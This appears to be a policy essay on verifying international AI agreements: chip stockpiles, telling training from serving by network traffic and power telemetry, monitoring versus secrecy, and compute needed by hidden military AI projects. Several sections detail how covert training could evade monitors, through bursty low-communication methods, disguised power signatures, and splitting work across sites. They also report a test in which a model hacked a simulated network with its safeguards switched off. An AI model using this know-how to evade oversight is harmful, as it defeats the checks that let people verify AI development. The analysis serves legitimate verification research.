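Stockpiled chips fall behind because manufacturers keep releasing faster ones, whereas oil stored for five years burns about as well as new oil. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell chips in late 2024, and Nvidia planned to release a still faster line, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2026, as it had in 2025, the H20s that Chinese companies bought before the ban would fall from about 1% of the total to about a third of 1%.

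An old chip keeps its price if buyers cannot get a better one. The price of H200 servers in China tripled while the chip was becoming outdated, so a Chinese company that had stored H200s in 2025 could have sold them at a large profit a year later. The same chips would have been a worse investment for an army, because the country's rivals could buy newer ones in the meantime.

Chips also differ from oil because using them does not consume them. A country that loses its oil imports must start drawing on its reserve at once, but one that loses its chip imports can keep running its existing data centres. It needs spares for chips that fail, and its AI industry will grow more slowly. But a chip stored in a warehouse sits unused during its most useful years. A government that wanted compute for a war would do better to let companies use the chips and take them over when it needed them. From outside,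 such a reserve would look like an ordinary commercial cloud.

Memory and chipmaking machines are more useful to stockpile than finished processors. Memory can go into processors that a company makes later, although it too becomes outdated. A chipmaking machine can keep producing for years, and its output may improve. The Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had raised the share of Huawei's Ascend chips that worked from 20% to 40% in about a year, which doubles the number of usable chips at the same rate of production. Purchases of machines are therefore better evidence than purchases of H20s that China is preparing for a long interruption in supply, though a country that only wanted its own chip industry would buy the same machines.

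## Cluster configuration as evidence of frontier training

The owner of 20,000 AI chips can link them into one machine for training or split them into hundreds of separate groups for serving models to users. A count of the chips doesn't show which the owner has done. *Frontier training*, which produces models at or near the most capable of the day, needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while serving can run on small groups that exchange little data with one another. A large, tightly linked cluster is therefore better evidence of frontier training than a customs record of the same number of chips. It is much weaker evidence of military work, because commercial AI companies build the same clusters.

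### Why training needs fast links

A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learns. In conventional training, many copies of the model each process a different part of the data and compute proposed changes to the parameters, called *gradients*. After every step, the copies combine their gradients so that they all begin the next step from the same model. The machines exchange updates so often that developers prefer to keep them in one building, as Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

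Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes for each gradient:

data sent per step = 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes (TB)

Each copy of the model sends about 1,340 gigabytes (GB) in each training step and receives the same amount. If a step takes 10 seconds, the copy must send 134 GB a second. A typical link between a data centre and the outside world carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 GB, a second, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). One copy would therefore fill about eleven of these links. Over a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second, a single exchange would take more than 15 days.

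In serving, a group of chips can answer a question without needing data from other groups. Suppose a rack of 72 chips generates 10,000 tokens a second per chip. At two bytes a token, the rack sends 1.4 MB a second, and training sends about 93,000 times as much. The real ratio may be smaller because, as Cankaya and colleagues note, services that stream their replies usually wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. That would raise the rack's output to about 145 MB a second and reduce the ratio to about 900. Training would still stand out, but a limit of 1 MB a second would be far too low for an honest service if the formatting were added before the data reached the meter.

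### Chips, cables and buildings

The model of chip a buyer has is a poor way to tell training from serving, even though suppliers and customs officials often know it and inspectors can read it off the hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an overview of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, most chips that run AI models can also train them. Some newer chips, such as Groq's, are specialised for serving and would probably be inefficient at the main stage of training, though a determined state might use them anyway. A large order of Nvidia's H20, which has fast memory but modest computing power, points towards serving more than an order of H100s does. These are engineering judgements, and their error rates have not been measured.

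Demand for AI agents is also making serving hardware more like training hardware. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures on the growth of agent capacity, each unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for serving agents in a year. The index behind these figures counts memory and the links between chips as well as chip speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explained in August that an agent returns repeatedly to the same long text, so the machines serving it need to pass stored results to one another quickly. Nvidia sells racks of 72 tightly linked chips for this work and advertises that they can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200. A fast-linked group of 72 chips is therefore no longer a sign of training, though a group of several thousand still is.

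Network equipment is more informative than the chips. A company that only wants to serve models has less reason to buy enough high-speed switches and cables to join 20,000 chips. Suppliers' records could show such an order, but not how the buyer used it. A draft treaty by MIRI would count machines as one cluster if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second. Parshall points out that nobody can enforce this when the equipment is sold, since the buyer can connect the machines later. Inspectors would have to trace the cables on site, and might have to return to check that nobody had rewired them.

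Satellites can help establish the size of a site but not how its chips are connected, so one training cluster of 20,000 chips looks the same from above as 156 separate groups of 128. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and that satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts.

An agreement could instead require owners to keep their chips in separate groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow ones between groups. Such groups could serve text models but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code.

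### Traffic between machines

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the machines. Generating text used about 10 KB a second and generating images peaked at about 700 KB a second, so an alarm set at 1 MB a second distinguished both from training. They also tried DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which each machine trains alone for 500 steps before the two combine their results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, which still set off the alarm.

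The experiment supports the basic calculation, but it used only four chips, far fewer than a production cluster has. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, so a real system would have to allow for loading. The monitor was software running on the owner's machines, so the owner could have falsified its readings. Evidence against an unwilling state would have to come from hardware that inspectors trusted.

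Traffic in and out of the building is easier to monitor than traffic inside it because it passes through fewer links, but it is less informative. When a company trains a model at one site, the gradients stay on the internal network. A busy site that sends almost nothing out is probably not serving outside customers, but it could be training a model, running internal research or doing something unrelated to AI.

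### Power draw over time

During training, a cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second, because its chips draw more power when they compute than when they exchange gradients. Clusters that serve models to users start and finish requests continually, so their power use fluctuates without a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect the training cycle with a single meter for the whole facility, provided the meter takes at least two readings a second. Most commercial smart meters in the United States record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so an electricity company's ordinary data could show that a site was busy but not that it was training a model.

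Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. The program was developed using data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The owner's software reports these readings, so the chips would need protection against tampering.

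Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second and could detect a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but recorded only the owner's declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. This method caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among serving, usually within about three seconds.

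| Method | Training detected | False alarms | Hardest disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings, nine chip types (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.9% | 3.06% | 43–87% |
| Probe on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 94–100% | Part of a 3% overall error rate | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Probe on one chip, declared work only (Kimpson) | At least 99.9% | 0.6% when serving, 0.1% when idle | At least 99.9% |
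| Simulated facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% | 1% | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day |

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a site declared to be serving models is really training them. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 32 and raises the probability to 78%. If the owner is using the most effective disguise, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability only from 10% to about 6%.

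Under continuous monitoring, even a 1% false-alarm rate for every five minutes would produce nearly three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine a day's readings, which lowers the rate to about one false alarm in a thousand days. Kimpson's single-chip monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if it were typical, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 alarms a day.

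Some lawful work also produces a regular pulse. Servers that only read incoming prompts may do so, as may a large batch of tests on a finished model. Kimpson's approach can allow for such work by recording it in advance, but its reliability depends on what the recording contains. When the recording left out the idle state, the monitor was in alarm for almost the entire time the chip was idle. That failure is obvious, but if the recording includes training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

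In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the methods that best hid training from the facility meter needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A state that relied on these methods would need roughly two to four times as much compute for the project, which would make its surplus capacity easier to notice.

### Training that resembles serving

These methods work best for the first and largest stage of conventional training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems and learns from its graded attempts. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as serving. Suppose 9,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips generate attempts and only 1,000 update the model. An inspector looking for a tightly linked training group would find one a tenth the size of the project.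 The other 9,000 chips would periodically need updated copies of the model, so frequent reloading might reveal the project. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave to later work whether their limits would stop reinforcement learning.

This gap is serious because reinforcement learning can achieve a lot with little compute. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 model had gained far more from a small amount of reinforcement learning than it would have if the same compute had gone to more first-stage training.

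Research by AI agents may involve no training. Epoch AI has noted that a large team of agents lets one project use more compute at once. On a power meter, such a team would look like a busy chatbot service. Daley adds that letting a model reason for longer can give it new abilities without a new training run. A cluster that only serves models could still be used to break an agreement that forbids certain military research.

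A training run can also span several sites. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) explain in *Pooling Europe's compute* that until recently frontier training had to be concentrated at one site, which was hard for Europe because no single site had enough power. Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Spreading a run over several buildings is therefore not suspicious in itself.

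*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, combined its updates only once every 38 minutes. If a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 could train at that interval, each site would send an average of about 0.6 GB a second, less than 5% of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit link. A site with 20,000 chips serving customers at the rates used earlier would send about 40 GB a second in replies, so the volume of outgoing traffic would not reveal the training.

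Other signs would remain. Training sends gradients back and forth between a few data centres, while serving a model sends replies to many customers, so the destinations of the traffic could reveal training if cloud companies shared their records. Each site also still trains in steps between exchanges, so its power use should still pulse. But inspectors would have to watch many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and that if the state is well resourced, inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

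### Commercial and military clusters look the same

Network equipment can show that frontier training is possible, and a power meter can show that some kind of training is probably under way, but neither shows who the model is for. A company training a chatbot and a defence ministry training a model to plan attacks would both link thousands of chips, exchange gradients and produce the same pulses in power draw. If a test flags 95% of military training clusters and 95% of commercial ones, the likelihood ratio for a military purpose is 1, so a flag doesn't change the probability of that purpose. A model trained for commercial customers may also be used by a military later without any change to the cluster.

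How much evidence of frontier training matters depends on what is forbidden. If an agreement bans all training above a certain size, detecting such a run nearly proves a breach, whatever the run's purpose. If the agreement bans only military training, or if there is no agreement and other states are worried, inspectors need other evidence, such as who pays for the cluster, who works there and what data the model learns from.

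A mismatch between a cluster's configuration and its declared purpose can be evidence of weapons intent, but it doesn't prove it. An owner who declares that a site only serves models, but has linked all 20,000 chips for training, needs to explain why. The reason may be innocent. A company may want to switch between serving and training as demand changes, or may have bought a standard design. If inspectors find that the site is training models, the declaration was false, but the owner may have been hiding a new product from competitors.

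### Monitoring and secrets

States may refuse the access that these methods need. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let each other monitor those runs. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also help a rival work out how fast the country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work. Analysts might even work out the pace of a laboratory's experiments by combining a series of brief compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases. Better AI will be able to extract more from the same records later, so a state has to consider that risk before it hands them over.

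Daley argues that this creates a loop. A state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections were also opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

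The power experiments partly support this worry. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used similar physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of AI models. But their facility meter records far less detail than their chip probe. It takes only two readings a second from a whole building, while the probe takes 10 million a second from one chip. If the meter works as well on real data centres as in simulation, states could get useful evidence of training while revealing much less.

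Daley proposes designing each monitoring system so that the inspected state can check what the system collects, keeps and discloses. The device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would partly allow this. It would record only short digital fingerprints of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the owner could confirm that inspectors received nothing else. If inspectors later questioned some of the traffic, the owner would have to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful than Daley that new tools can make agreements credible without exposing secrets. Daley considers this unproven when the opponent is a state.

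Until someone does, a refusal to allow monitoring will be ambiguous evidence, as Iran's was after the bombing. A state that is not running forbidden training may still refuse in order to protect lawful intelligence work at the data centre.

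## How much compute forbidden or military AI work needs

A prohibited AI programme might need a million chips or fewer than ten. The fourth premise of the argument from surplus capacity is that such a programme would usually produce a surplus. Whether this is true therefore depends on what the programme does. A state could train a frontier model, adapt an existing model, train a narrow model for a military or biological task, or use a finished model for a forbidden task.

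Developers measure training in operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run typically gets about 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing a project's total operations by the number one H100 performs in 100 days gives the number of H100s the project would occupy for that time. Training with 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the number of H100s.

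| Work | Example | Operations | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Frontier training | Largest run of late 2026, if growth continued | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 800,000 |
| Frontier training | Grok 3, from the American company xAI | 4 × 10²⁶ | 120,000 |
| Narrow model | ESM3, which designs proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 300 |
| Narrow model | AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes | 3 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Adapting a model | 70 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens of new text | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1 |
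| Using a model | 10,000 break-ins to a simulated network | Not estimated | 230 |

### Training a frontier model

The figure for Grok 3 comes from Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* Grok 3's training run was the largest known when they wrote, about 20 times the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 run. The first row of the table is an extrapolation that assumes the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year. A secret Chinese run of the extrapolated size would take up more than a quarter of the 2.8 million H100e that Zakaria estimated China could use, and would draw about a gigawatt.

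A state willing to stay behind the frontier could use far less compute. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, equivalent to about 1,200 chips running for 100 days. All these figures cover only the final training run, and a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and failed attempts. A project that copied published methods would need fewer experiments than one inventing its own.

How much compute a forbidden run needs also depends on where an agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed number of operations. The strictest limit, in MIRI's draft treaty, is 10²⁴ operations, which about 290 H100s would reach in 100 days. The loosest is 10²⁷, which would take about 290,000 H100s the same time. A surplus of chips big enough to break the loosest limit would be much easier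 to notice, but that limit would also permit a training run more than twice the size of Grok 3's.

### Adapting a model or training a narrow one

Adapting a model takes little compute because somebody else has already done most of the training. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap was six to seven months for cybersecurity.

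Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. To train a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, roughly the text of 75,000 long books, a developer would need:

6 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations

That is about a day's work for 123 H100s. Fewer chips could do it more slowly, as long as they had enough memory to hold the model. Reinforcement learning can take much more compute. MIRI's draft treaty would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations, but about 29 H100s could reach even that limit in 100 days.

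Adapting a model can't add much that isn't in the original model or the new data. A military that wanted a better planner than any open model might still have to train its own. But a modified open model could be enough for sorting intelligence reports or writing malicious code.

Narrow models also tend to be small. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which it published in 2021 and which changed structural biology, in about 11 days on processors with the combined speed of roughly eight H100s. ESM3, a later protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about 350 times as many operations, but 300 H100s could still have trained it in 100 days. Both show how much computing a state might need for a comparable biological model, though neither is a weapon, and a weapons programme would also need laboratories and suitable data.

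Many military models have to be small because they run on drones or missiles, so inspecting data centres would not reveal their use. An inspector would have to examine the weapon itself. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks detailed regulation of such devices "faces severe political challenges".

Procurement records are consistent with small projects. The 56 restricted Nvidia chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The buyers obtained them through companies without the proper credentials, as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 450 chips at $30,000 each.

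If all 56 chips were H100s, a laboratory that had all of them could train a model the size of AlphaFold 2 about 60 times in 100 days. But the chips were spread among several buyers, and some had civilian uses. One contract in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) was for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, part of a project to equip smart classrooms. C4ADS considered this especially worrying because of the Chinese government's surveillance of ethnic minorities.

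These records show that buyers with defence ties sometimes want only a few chips. An army has little reason to announce a secret project in a public tender, so the records probably miss the most sensitive purchases and can't show how much compute China's military has.

### Using a finished model

A state may not need to train a model. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, without human help, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that there were 12 runs and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

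If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, an attack that uses $168 of compute takes 56 chip-hours, or seven hours on one eight-chip server. Ten thousand such attacks would take 560,000 chip-hours, which 64 chips could supply in a year.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. But even if a real attack took 100 times as much compute, it would cost about $17,000 and would not affect any estimate of a country's compute.

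A hostile state also couldn't simply buy this version of the model. It would have to steal the parameters, get round the safeguards, or wait for an equally good open model. If open models stayed six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, such a model might appear in mid-2027.

Using a finished model takes a lot of compute only when a state does it on a large scale. If a chip-hour costs $3, the quickest run used about three H100s. A military research project with 10,000 agents working at that rate around the clock would need about 31,000 H100s and 40 megawatts, which is a sizeable data centre but could pass for a commercial one.

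### Which projects outsiders could see

Ten thousand H100e fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they draw about 10 megawatts and usually need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such equipment stands out on a small building. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

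A data centre of 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. One computer program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the physical clues become less distinctive as sites shrink.

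Frontier training is the only project in the table that clearly needs a site satellites could pick out. Detection will get harder as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could do as much computing as a 105-megawatt site does now.

Outsiders may be able to see a data centre without being able to tell whether it is surplus. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, nearly all of them presumably for ordinary business. To identify a surplus, an analyst would have to show that a country didn't need one of its data centres.

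### The AI Futures Project's covert effort

The best-developed public estimate of a hidden AI project comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The group estimated with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

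*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, says inspectors would find about 98.5% of AI chips, and the remaining 1.5% might be in secret use. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new ones from the start. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others.

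In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the project's rivals use roughly 200 times as much compute for that work as the project has. The group calculated that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

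The estimate generously assumes that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently. More chips would stay hidden if the search were slow or unfocused, or if China began its effort three years ahead instead of one. The forecasters disagreed about hidden projects while writing the scenario and still consider their estimates very uncertain.

Some critics think a small share of compute could be more dangerous than the scenario implies. In 100 days, 500,000 H100s could do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, four times as many as Grok 3's training took. If the project also discovered a much more efficient way to train, its share of the world's chips would matter less. To prevent this, the scenario restricts research into new training methods but lets the number of chips grow, so that a project with few chips falls further behind. But a secret laboratory could find the methods that others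 had agreed not to pursue. Alexander accepts that such agreements would stop working once academic-grade hardware was enough to train dangerous AI.

Other critics think the group has overestimated the danger, because a hidden project couldn't easily replace its chips as they failed and its staff would have to keep the secret for a decade. One critic expected most of the chips to break within about five years. The group thought someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e even without new technology. It was more confident that better lie detectors and methods of verifying AI work would have ruled out such a project by 2040 in its scenario.

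Spreading the chips among many small sites would make each site harder to detect, but it would also make the operation harder to keep secret. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a secret frontier training run spread out this way would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that some of the technicians would probably reveal it. This is a good argument about frontier training, but it is much less reassuring about a biological model that needs 300 chips, because a handful of trusted people could look after those in one building.

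### A hidden project compared with the error in chip counts

A project as large as the one the AI Futures Project describes would be smaller than the uncertainty in current chip counts. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, which it puts at roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That implies a world total of about 22 million H100e.

| | H100e | Share of the world total |
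|---|---:|---:|
| Chips smuggled into China, low estimate | 290,000 | 1.3% |
| Chips smuggled into China, high estimate | 1,600,000 | 7.3% |
| Hidden project, low estimate | 22,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden project, high estimate | 310,000 | 1.4% |

The figures for a hidden project come from applying the group's percentages to the 2025 total. The low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100e, more than four times the size of the largest of these projects. An analyst's error about smuggled chips alone could therefore be much larger than an entire hidden project.

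The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem for an agreement with inspections. Epoch AI's range is based on what outsiders can infer from court cases and news reports, while the AI Futures Project estimated what would remain hidden after two governments had opened their records and searched for chips. Such a search would also reduce the uncertainty about smuggling. But before any agreement exists, an analyst trying to tell whether a state is cheating has to work with something closer to Epoch AI's range.

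Ownership records leave a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary small companies.

A hidden project might not produce an apparent surplus. If a state keeps its chips secret, they are missing from the count, and inspectors would need to compare deliveries with declared stocks, as they did with Iraq's growth medium. If the project instead borrows chips in a commercial data centre, the count includes them, but the owner can describe this use as research or customer service. The Soviet Union similarly put Biopreparat's weapons plants inside a real civilian industry.

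The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 for small projects. In the earlier example of commercial overbuilding, 70% of peaceful states had surplus compute. If a project that needed a few hundred chips raised the chance of an apparent surplus to 71%, the ratio would be 1.01. Finding a surplus would raise the probability of such a project from 10% to 10.1%, and finding none would lower it to about 9.7%.

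### A race for the most capable system

A state that wanted the world's most capable AI system couldn't build it with a small amount of compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI requires compute and will rely on it more as systems gain wider abilities. Small projects might produce dangerous tools, but a state that fell far behind its rivals in chips would find it hard to overtake them at the frontier.

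Berg and Ho estimated how large an American national project could become if the government pooled private companies' chips. They calculated that by the end of 2027 it could have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips and carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. If the project received the same share of the American economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, its budget would be about $244 billion a year.

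They were asking what was physically possible, not predicting that a government would do it. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but cut off its supply of chips. Engineers would also need time for experiments and trial runs before they could safely attempt anything so large, however much money they had. A project a tenth of that size would still have 2.7 million H100e, about as many as Zakaria estimated for all of China.

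Outsiders would almost certainly notice 7.4 gigawatts of computing at one site. They might not realise it was a government project, because companies build on a similar scale. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have 5 gigawatts, and four American companies expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, about three times the Apollo-sized budget.

The national project might not add any chips to the country's total either. Berg and Ho got 27 million by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies and assuming that the government took control of most of the chips. An analyst comparing national capacity with civilian need would see the same number of chips before and after the takeover, and could not use power readings to distinguish the project's training from a company's. The takeover would change who used the chips, and the signs would include cloud companies turning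 away customers and rival laboratories moving their staff to one project.

It is also uncertain whether China wants to race in this way. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve many sectors of the economy and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work. China's government could be hiding a more ambitious aim, and its priorities could change. But if Chan is right, most of China's military AI may consist of adapted models and narrow systems, which need too few chips to create a noticeable surplus.
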